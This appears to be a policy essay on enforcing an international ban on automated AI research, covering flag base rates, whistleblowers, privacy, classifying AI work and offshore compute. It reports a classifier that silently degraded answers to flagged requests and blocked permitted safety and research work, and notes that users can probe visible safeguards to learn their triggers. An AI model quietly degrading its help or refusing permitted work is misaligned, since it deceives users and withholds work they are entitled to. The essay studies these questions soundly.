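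Inspectors could do better by investigating only customers with several flags. Suppose there are 10,000 customers with 100 sessions each, and all the hidden project's sessions come from one of them. An innocent customer would get one false flag on average. If the errors were independent, meaning that one false flag didn't make another more likely, the chance of an innocent customer getting ten or more would be below one in ten million. Since the hidden project would get about 90 flags, a threshold of ten would then identify it almost perfectly.

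But the errors aren't independent, because a classifier that mistakes one lawful machine-learning job for restricted research will probably make the same mistake with the next. Suppose 111 of the customers are lawful machine-learning firms whose work the classifier can't distinguish from the hidden project. It flags 90 percent of the sessions from these firms and the hidden project, and none from anyone else. The total number of false flags is 9,990, almost the same as before, but now 112 customers have about 90 flags each. Only one of them has a hidden project, so the chance that a given suspect is guilty is still 0.9 percent. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the guilty customer has no more flags than the others.

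Grouping the flags is still worthwhile, since an agency can more easily send questions to 112 firms than check 10,089 sessions. But it can't treat the flags as proof, or even as good grounds for a search. To narrow the list further, it needs evidence whose errors have different causes, such as a registered plan that doesn't match the firm's computing jobs or a report from someone who works there.

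### Whistleblowers

An employee can explain what a project is for, which most of the records don't show. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Both are well established, and a whistleblower programme needs no new technology and much less surveillance than reading everyone's prompts.

Whistleblowers need protection, particularly from governments that are breaking an agreement. Under *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely. Revealing a protected identity without authorisation would violate the treaty. If the treaty's agency received credible information, it could also make a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar right to demand short-notice inspections, but according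 to Scher none has ever used it.

Potential whistleblowers also need a way to reach the inspectors. An employer or a state might watch their computers or even their homes, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

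The visits could also help inspectors detect task splitting. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors show employees the parts of a company's declarations that concern their own work. The engineer who ran the sweep may know nothing about the training recipe, but if the company had declared her 400 runs as tests of a system for detecting billing errors, she would know that this was false. She could then expose the project without understanding it. However, if the company had described each part accurately and left out only how the parts were connected, she would have nothing to correct.

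Scher models rewards on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. People whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Payments fell from $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to WNN's *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments*.

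The programme shows that people will come forward, but also that their reports need a lot of sorting. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent around 12,000. In the same year, 48 people received awards and 275 had their claims denied. Awards usually come years after a tip, so these numbers don't give a success rate, but they suggest that an AI agency would also receive far more reports than useful cases, and it would need staff to act on them. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reported that the SEC's enforcement actions fell by nearly 22 percent to 456 in 2025, even as tips and complaints rose.

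A percentage of the money collected would be a poor reward for reporting illegal AI research. One whistleblower in the SEC's report helped an investigation substantially but was paid nothing, because the agency had collected no money by the time it made its final decision. A secret laboratory may have no revenue to pay a fine, and the heaviest penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill are prison and the dissolution of the company. A fixed reward from public funds would be more dependable. Rewards can encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the claim independently.

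The people who know most about a project may also be guilty. The SEC pays whistleblowers who took part in wrongdoing, but it reduced four awards in 2025 because the recipient had participated or profited. A research manager facing up to 20 years in prison would care much more about immunity than the size of an award. An AI law would probably have to offer leniency to the first person who reported a project. Otherwise, the only employee who understood the whole project would have a strong reason to stay silent.

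Automation makes this problem worse. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's first Gemini models. They warn that such teams could shrink as AI takes over engineering, leaving fewer people to report a violation or give inconsistent answers in interviews.

The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people understand it. Suppose each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 85 people, the number listed as core contributors to GPT-4, the chance of at least one report is 82 percent. With ten it is 18 percent, and with two it is 4 percent. The real chances would also depend on how carefully the company chose those people, and a company hiding a project would be unlikely to choose them at random.

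Even a heavily automated company would need people to maintain the data centre, buy chips and approve budgets. These employees could expose a hidden building or a large undeclared cluster. They would be much less useful for finding a split project run on declared chips, because they would see only a data centre doing its normal work.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse illegal research and report it. A company could remove this behaviour, but the people who did so could become witnesses. Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. AI agents also communicate in text that a company can store, whereas people can discuss a project without leaving a record. Automation may therefore replace human witnesses with better records, at least at companies that keep the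 records and let inspectors see them. At a hidden site, inspectors would not have these records to make up for the loss of witnesses.

### The cost to privacy

In the base-rate example, inspectors who read every flagged session would read 9,999 innocent ones for every million sessions. People use coding agents on medical software, unreleased products and legal documents, so many of those sessions would contain information their users had good reason to keep private. Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could damage work that the agreement allows. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let inspectors track the whereabouts of some researchers, including people who had worked on restricted subjects before such work became illegal.

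Companies and governments would also worry about trade secrets. An inspector has to understand a cheaper training recipe to recognise it, and might then take that knowledge home. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the inspectors came from the other state in 58 of 61 inspection arrangements under bilateral arms-control agreements. If the United States and China followed that pattern, their officials would examine each other's AI research. An automated reviewer that reported only violations would reduce the risk, but each country would have to trust that the other could not secretly influence the software.

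Limiting the monitoring to declared, high-risk organisations would protect most people from being monitored and might make the flags more useful. If the 100 hidden sessions were among 10,000 rather than a million, the classifier from the example would produce 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. But it would probably make more mistakes at an AI company, where much of the lawful work resembles the restricted kind. If it wrongly flagged 20 percent of innocent sessions, only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. Human auditors could still check the roughly 2,000 flags, especially if they could ask the engineers about them.

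Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. That limit is sensible for rules on large models, but it would exclude the cheaper-training project, whose sweep needs 16 chips for about two weeks. A government would have to either monitor much more widely or accept a high chance of missing projects of this size.

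### A blind trial

The disagreement between drafters and sceptics could be tested. A cooperating AI company could supply records from several finished research projects, mixed with records of ordinary programming, maintenance and unrelated machine-learning work. Someone outside the audit team would remove project names and any document that revealed the answer. The auditors would then try to work out which tasks belonged together and what they were for, without knowing how many projects there were. Some sets of records should contain no research project, to show how often auditors report one anyway.

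The auditors should try this first with only a model provider's logs, then with computing records as well, and finally with access to internal documents and staff. Comparing the results would show how much each kind of access adds, and whether that justifies the loss of privacy. The trial should include projects run by large human teams and projects run by a few people with agents. Hidden projects should also be rare in the trial, because auditors who succeed when one task in ten is suspicious may fail when only one in 10,000 is.

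Inspectors would find it easier to reconstruct past projects than ones whose organisers expected an inspection. A second round could therefore use records from a team that had tried, under controlled conditions, to keep the parts of a harmless project separate. Baker and colleagues already call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing of verification methods in general. METR and Redwood have tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which suggests that at least one large developer would tolerate something similar.

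If auditors could reconstruct most projects from logs alone and rarely accused innocent teams, the drafters would have a strong case for monitoring providers. If the auditors succeeded only with internal documents and interviews, the drafters would have more reason to embed auditors at the largest companies, which would leave small firms mostly unwatched. If the auditors failed even with full access, inspectors would have to wait until a company used its results in a large training run, where they could at least compare the new method with the approved ones.

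## Can AI research be told apart from ordinary programming?

The auditors in that trial would first have to agree on which tasks count as AI research. In the cheaper-training project, the faster low-level code is the hardest part to classify, because someone can request it without mentioning AI. People disagree about whether the request and the code are enough to tell if the work is AI research.

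Anthropic has acted on the view that AI research can often be told apart from ordinary programming. When it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it added a classifier for requests aimed at "frontier LLM development" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind behind chatbots). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives as examples the systems that prepare and run the first stage of training, the software that spreads training over many chips, and the design of AI chips. The company expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected.

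A post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, replies that the border between frontier development and other AI research is extremely blurry, "if it exists at all". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If so, the disputed requests are a normal part of writing AI software.

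### What the faster code could be for

A processor has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. If it multiplies two large grids of numbers in the obvious way, it fetches the same numbers from slow memory again and again. Programmers therefore cut the grids into tiles that fit in fast memory, so that the processor does as much work as possible on each tile before fetching the next.

Multiplying an *n* × *d* grid by a *d* × *m* grid takes about 2*ndm* operations and, without tiles, about 2*ndm* fetches. Square tiles *b* numbers wide reduce the fetches to about 2*ndm*/*b*, so tiles 64 numbers wide cut them by a factor of 64. The answer stays the same apart from rounding. The best tile size depends on the chip and the dimensions of the grids, so an agent that can try many versions is well suited to finding it.

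Faster code for multiplying large grids of numbers would let a weather model that relies on this operation finish its forecast sooner. It would also make a chatbot cost less to run, because a chatbot produces each word by multiplying its input *X* by its parameters *W*. Training uses the same multiplication and two more of the same size, *X*ᵀ*G* and *GW*ᵀ, where *G* records how the model's error depends on each number in *XW*, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Code that speeds up only *XW* therefore makes answers cheaper and speeds up about a third of this arithmetic when the company trains the chatbot's successor.

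The type of chip is a poor clue to whether work is AI research. *Waypoint* (2026) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source coding agent, used a list of multiplications that language models perform to look for quick ways to choose tiles (the blocks into which a large calculation is split) on ordinary processors. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar agent that improved code for Google's AI chips, but that code was for encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. An inspector who judged by the hardware would mistake the first case for ordinary programming and the second for AI research.

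The dimensions of the grids are a better clue. DeepSeek-V3, for example, represents each piece of text as a row of 7,168 numbers, so a request for fast multiplication at that width would suggest the code was for a similar language model. It wouldn't show whether the user meant to run the model or train a better one. A request for a general library, which has to be fast at every size, wouldn't give this clue.

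### Three grades of work

It helps to sort optimisation work by what a change affects.

| Grade | What a change affects | Part of the cheaper-training project |
|---|---|---|
| General software, such as compilers and mathematical libraries | Programs of every kind | The low-level code, if it works for any grid |
| Machine-learning software, such as code that spreads training over many chips | The speed or cost of training and running models | The low-level code, if the engineer tunes it to one model |
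| Learning methods, such as the order of training data or the design of the model | What a frontier model learns from a given amount of training | The settings sweep and the write-up |

An inspector could often identify a change in learning methods by training a small model twice from the same starting point on the same data, once with the change and once without. If the two finished models match apart from rounding, the change affects only speed or cost. Some changes affect both speed and learning. For example, storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 makes the chips faster and slightly alters what the model learns.

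General software and machine-learning software are harder to separate because code often moves from one to the other. An engineer may write a routine for one model and later add it to a public library, where weather forecasters can use it.

These grades don't measure how much a change speeds up AI development. In a video transcribed by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says that the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human intervention. Adding a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Claude learned nothing new from the move, so the work was purely machine-learning software, but it gave the company another supply of chips. Brown was speaking to potential investors and had reason to choose a flattering example. Even so, a law that restricted only learning methods would allow this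 kind of work, while the MIRI draft could cover some machine-learning software because it is concerned with the computation that training needs.

### What general agents have done for AI training

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a general coding agent that improves programs, in May 2025. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from its database and uses a language model to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database for the next round. It keeps some variety among the saved versions so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

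One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's main family of models. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve worked only from measured running times, with no details of the hardware, yet found tiles that made the routine 23 percent faster on average than the human experts' version. Google DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine had taken up about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

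A 1 percent saving shortens a three-month training run by only about a day. But the case is the closest real equivalent of the faster code in the running example, and it shows how little an agent's task has to reveal about its purpose. The engineers knew that the routine was for Gemini, but to choose better tiles, AlphaEvolve needed only a program, a test of correctness and a way to time the code. The same agent also improved the general software that Google uses to assign jobs to machines in its data centres.

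Anthropic's training-code task is easier to classify. Each time the company releases a model, it asks that model to make code for training a small language model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

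The company warns that these are not real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* notes that the code is also far from frontier work, since it runs only on ordinary processors. The comparison between models is more reliable because each started from the same code.

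Anyone reading that code would see that it trains a language model, so machine-learning software can sometimes be recognised from its content. But the code doesn't show how much the work matters, since a student's exercise could look much the same. The results also weaken the case for exempting "routine" optimisation, which a legislature might want to do. If an agent can do in one session what a skilled researcher couldn't do in a day, an easy request may still have a large effect.

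Other agents have worked directly on learning methods. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds, it used earlier results to plan later experiments and modestly improved the model's test scores. An observer could identify this as AI research without knowing the user's intentions.

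In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. This too was clearly AI research, and its purpose was safety. A classifier that correctly labelled it as AI research would still block work that most supporters of a ban want to continue.

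### What happened when Anthropic drew a line

At first, when Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 flagged a request, the company's system made the model less effective, for instance by altering the prompt, without telling the user. In the original text, which Willison quotes, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

If the same share applied to the million coding sessions in the previous section's example, it would produce 300 flags instead of about 10,000. At 15 minutes each, one person could check them in 75 hours. But the share is only Anthropic's estimate of how often the classifier would act. It doesn't measure how many flags would be correct or how much frontier work would go undetected, and users couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see.

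After two days of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company explained that it had first hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, it said, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

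Under the fair-notice rule, a classifier that enforced a criminal statute would probably have to be visible and, because of that trade-off, broader than the one behind Anthropic's 0.03 percent figure.

Classifying too much work as AI research does harm even when nobody is imprisoned for it. One commenter on the LessWrong post was moved to the older model while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The poster and several friends who do safety research couldn't tell whether the original safeguard covered their work, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. These few anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but they show how an unclear boundary discourages people whose work is permitted. Dean Ball, who would allow weak recursion, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that he fears policy will "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI".

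Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it deliberately sets its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A company can tolerate many false alarms more easily than a government can, because a wrongly flagged customer can usually get an answer from another model, while someone wrongly flagged under the Sanders–Casar bill could face a criminal investigation.

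### The Institute for Security and Technology's approach

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines the latter as a process in which an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code, becomes meaningfully more capable as a result, and uses the improved version to make further improvements.

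Suppose an agent speeds up the multiplication routine used to train its successor. The routine is arguably part of the successor's training process, but faster code makes a model more capable only if the company uses the saved computing time for more training. Nobody can tell from one request whether the next model will carry out the next round of improvement. So under IST's definition, a single optimisation request can be a step in recursive self-improvement but can never amount to it on its own.

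This result is sensible, but it means a regulator has to examine more than a single request. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of an IST series, asks which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards. A company could describe its configuration when it registers its plans, including what code the agents may change and who approves the changes.

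IST acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, and it aims to work out thresholds with developers, evaluators and governments. A regulator would also lack the facts to apply them. Frontier companies don't systematically report how much computing they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND.

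### Judging by the codebase, the user or the later use

If the content of a request isn't enough to identify it as AI research, a regulator could look at its context. Any method of doing this would flag some lawful work and miss some AI research.

| Test | Lawful work it would catch | Research it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which codebase the agent changes | Repairs and security fixes in an AI company's systems | Improvements to outside libraries that the company uses |
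| Who makes the request | Billing, security and safety work at AI companies | Work by contractors, academics and small firms |
| Where the result ends up | General software that an AI company later adopts | Work that the company has not yet used, or uses in secret |

The codebase test is less precise than it sounds, because most changes to an AI company's code are mundane. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors (errors that occur when one program sends requests to another) by a factor of a thousand. In another case, a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. That repair helped training, but few people would call it research. A regulator could limit the test to files that control what a model learns, such as its data and settings. This would cover the settings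 sweep and exclude both repairs, but it would also exclude the faster code.

Deciding access by who the user is works better where a profession has a recognised need. Fable's safeguards also block many requests in biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model isn't yet usable for professional drug development. The company plans to give trusted biologists access. In AI research, the people easiest to vet work at the frontier companies, and they are the people a ban is mainly meant to stop. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes a slowdown, suggested that anyone who wants one should bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier work and let everyone else use it. That rule would be simple to write, but the company's safety researchers would need an exemption, and people inside the company would again dispute which work counts as AI research.

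The best evidence that the faster code helps to build a successor is a company's later use of it in a frontier training run. The duty to seek approval would have to fall on that company, since the programmer who wrote the code for a weather model may never learn where it went. But a frontier training run depends on a great deal of general software, including the operating system, and a company can't reasonably seek approval for all of it. A narrower rule could cover only changes that the company made or paid for since its last frontier model. That rule would cover AlphaEvolve's routine for Gemini but not a routine from a public software library.

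A regulator could also combine the tests. It could use content to identify work on learning methods, judge machine-learning software only once it is used, and leave general software alone. An engineer could then freely write the faster code, but her company would have to declare it before using it in a frontier model. This seems to me the least harmful way to draw the line, although it gives up any chance of stopping such work early.

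### Measuring agreement among experts

Researchers could measure whether any of these lines is clear enough for a law. They would take several hundred real tasks from coding agents' logs, with the owners' permission, and ask independent experts to assign each one to a grade. The experts should include AI researchers, programmers from other fields and people who have worked as inspectors. They would first see only the request, then the code, then the codebase and information about the user, and would classify the task again at each step.

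The simple rate of agreement would be misleading, because most tasks are obviously ordinary. Suppose two experts each label 10 of 1,000 tasks as AI research, but choose only two of the same ones. They agree on those two and on 982 ordinary tasks, or 98.4 percent of the total. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each expert had handed out the same number of labels at random. Here *p*ₑ is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ is only 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A company whose engineer faced prosecution over one of the 18 tasks that either expert picked could show that the two had disagreed about 16 of them.

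Experts can also agree and be wrong. They might all call a multiplication routine ordinary programming even though its owner had used it to train a frontier model. The sample should therefore include tasks whose later use the researchers know but the experts don't.

Experts will probably agree that a new learning method for a frontier model is AI research and that a faster weather library isn't, so their labels for the machine-learning software in between would matter most. If they agreed on those labels after seeing only the request and the program, a provider could screen such requests fairly. If they needed to know how the software was later used, a law that punished engineers for the request itself would punish them for something that experts couldn't recognise at the time.

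## Would the experiments move to countries outside the agreement?

Even a clear line between AI research and ordinary programming matters only where the law applies. The company in the running example could do its research in a country that hasn't joined the agreement.

Sceptics say that a single such state makes a ban pointless, because once someone there discovers a more efficient training recipe, they can send it anywhere. Supporters of a treaty partly agree. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must cover all countries to be effective, but they think the United States and China could bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. Chip controls would then hold back any country that stayed out.

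*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that no government that understood superintelligence would want to stay outside a ban, because superintelligence would kill that government's people too. But nobody expects research that cuts training costs by 15 percent to kill them, so a government could fear superintelligence and still welcome the data centres and jobs that come with smaller projects.

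### What members could still regulate

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in a non-party state, and a company doing restricted research there might not be breaking any local law.

Members could still make rules for their own citizens abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a ban that didn't mention conduct abroad would probably leave an American engineer free to do the research in another country. Congress can also apply its laws to foreign companies that Americans own, as it did in 2012 with sanctions on Iran.

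Members could refuse to export chips to countries outside the agreement, and could forbid their cloud and AI companies to serve customers there. Keeping out the results of experiments done there is harder, because border controls can't stop a training method that fits in a few pages. But a member could forbid companies on its territory to train models with unapproved methods, wherever the methods came from.

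Most of the cheaper-training project can cross a border as data.

| Step | What can cross a border as data | Hardware the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Everything | An ordinary computer |
| Faster low-level code | The code | At least one chip of the intended type, to time the code |
| Settings sweep | The instructions and the scores | 16 H100s for about 15 days |
| Test suite | The code | A few chips, to run the models it checks |
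| Write-up | Everything | An ordinary computer |

The coding agent needs chips too, but they can be in any country with an internet connection. A member country could order its AI companies to refuse foreign customers who do restricted research. Anthropic says Chinese developers opened 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that some customers would get around such an order. Anyone can also run a published model without an account.

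Only the sweep needs much hardware, and an engineer in California could start all 400 runs remotely on chips in another country. That would avoid a rule about chips in the United States but not a rule against the research, because she would still be doing it in California. To avoid a rule against the research, the company would have to move the people who direct the work or hire others abroad. Automation makes this easier, since a few people with capable agents might replace a large team.

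### Chinese companies and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Some Chinese companies responded by moving their computing to countries where the chips were available.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. According to an extract from the same Wall Street Journal article on Slashdot, the employer had earlier worked through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits, the data centre asked the employer to use a Malaysian company instead, so the employer registered one with three Malaysian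 directors and an offshore parent. The engineers took home several hundred gigabytes of results, around a hundredth of what they had brought. Malaysia said it was verifying the reports (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used*, 2025).

An inspector could have noticed the newly registered tenant with an offshore parent, or the foreign engineers who arrived to do its work. The project to make training cheaper would leave fewer signs, because its instructions and results would fit in an email.

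Later deals were larger. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which the Indonesian operator bought only after finding its Chinese customer. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200 chips in Malaysia, partly for AI research and development. DeepSeek still trained its models in China because it had collected enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans, according to Jacobs' *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

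These companies appeared to be acting lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Smuggling is a separate problem. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Singapore and Malaysia have made their own inquiries.

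In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rented computing, which it said was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed this threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster would have about 108 times the threshold amount of computing.

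Several provisions are meant to prevent evasion. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Chip sellers must ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt. A licence is also needed when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

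An AI treaty could copy much of this, but it would need a far lower threshold. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, 758 H100s could run the settings sweep in under eight hours and complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the draft's ban begins, in about 15 days. According to the National Law Review, the rule's text also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule abolished a separate control on exporting the weights of AI models, which the government had never enforced. The rule therefore restricts computing but doesn't make it harder to send a finished model home.

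BIS may not have the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a new statute. The Act would let BIS regulate remote access as well as physical exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties have sponsored a Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January.

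The rule already seems to be having an effect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any purpose, unless the recipient or its parent company is American and the supplier reports the shipments. An industry source told Yicai Global that Nvidia had temporarily suspended server shipments to the four Asian countries (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). The same article quotes an expert who expects data centres there to look for customers outside China or try Chinese chips. The work may also move again. The US government accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asia, and NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* mentions reports that the company had sought access through data centres in Europe.

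This history supports the claim that large-scale relocation is visible, since journalists found most of these deals, but not the claim that it is slow. ByteDance's partner in Malaysia was founded in late 2023 and was leasing H100 servers to ByteDance by February 2025. BIS first restricted chips bought for Chinese companies in third countries in October 2023, then took three years to issue its rule.

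The comparison with a treaty is imperfect. China's government hadn't forbidden these companies to train models, so they didn't risk punishment at home. If a company moved its research abroad to escape a ban, its own government could search its offices and arrest its managers. Malaysia would also have much less to gain by hosting the work if China and the United States both belonged to the treaty. But the cheaper-training project would be easier to move, because it needs only 16 chips and these companies wanted hundreds or thousands.

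### An embryo made in New York and implanted in Mexico

A medical case from 2016 shows how a restricted procedure can be divided between two countries. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. The mother carried the disease in the DNA of her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy. Zhang's team used mitochondrial replacement to avoid passing it on. They removed the chromosomes from a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, replaced them with the mother's chromosomes, and fertilised the egg with the father's sperm.

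The team did this in New York, then sent the embryo to Mexico, where doctors placed it in the mother's womb. A boy was born in April 2016. Since December 2015, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose modified DNA could pass to later generations. A clinical trial of this kind needs the FDA's permission, so nobody could lawfully run one in the United States. Zhang told New Scientist that in Mexico "there are no rules".

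That arrangement was legally doubtful in both countries. In August 2017 the FDA wrote to Zhang that he had needed its permission to create the embryo and had no right to export it. It also objected that he was still advertising the technique after promising not to use it in the United States without permission. The legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued that the transfer had probably also broken Mexican rules, which allowed research on assisted fertilisation only to treat infertility.

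The case is encouraging for drafters because the FDA claimed authority over the step in New York and the embryo's transport, rather than treating the whole procedure as Mexican. A ban on automated AI research could similarly cover anyone who writes the low-level code or plans the sweep within the country, even if the runs take place abroad. To make this clear, the statute could forbid doing any part of a restricted project in the country or sending any part abroad for completion.

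The case is less encouraging about enforcement. The FDA's letter came 16 months after the birth and announced no penalty. The agency could also learn from the team's published paper which step had happened where. Zhang wanted credit for a medical first, but a company hiding a training recipe would want to keep its work secret. An embryo also has to be physically carried across a border, whereas a training recipe can be emailed, which leaves a regulator little to object to at the border. After the letter, Zhang worked with a clinic in Kyiv that offered the technique to infertile women. A warning from one country's regulator may lead people to move the remaining steps abroad too.

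### Trade measures against states that stay out

Treaties can penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, forbids members to trade those chemicals with non-members. Members also had to ban imports from non-members of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep producing the chemicals but would lose most of its foreign customers and suppliers. It could avoid the trade ban without joining if it proved that it was following the rules.

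By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty. The trade ban was not the only reason. China and India joined only after members had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and by then manufacturers were developing substitutes. For an AI treaty, the closest equivalent of the fund would be the access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues suggest offering.

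The protocol was less successful with goods whose production leaves no trace. Its members considered banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A model trained with a forbidden recipe poses the same problem, because its answers don't show how the developer trained it. Members of an AI agreement could ask a foreign developer for its training records before letting it sell in their markets, but the developer could falsify them, and a country outside the agreement wouldn't have to let anyone check.

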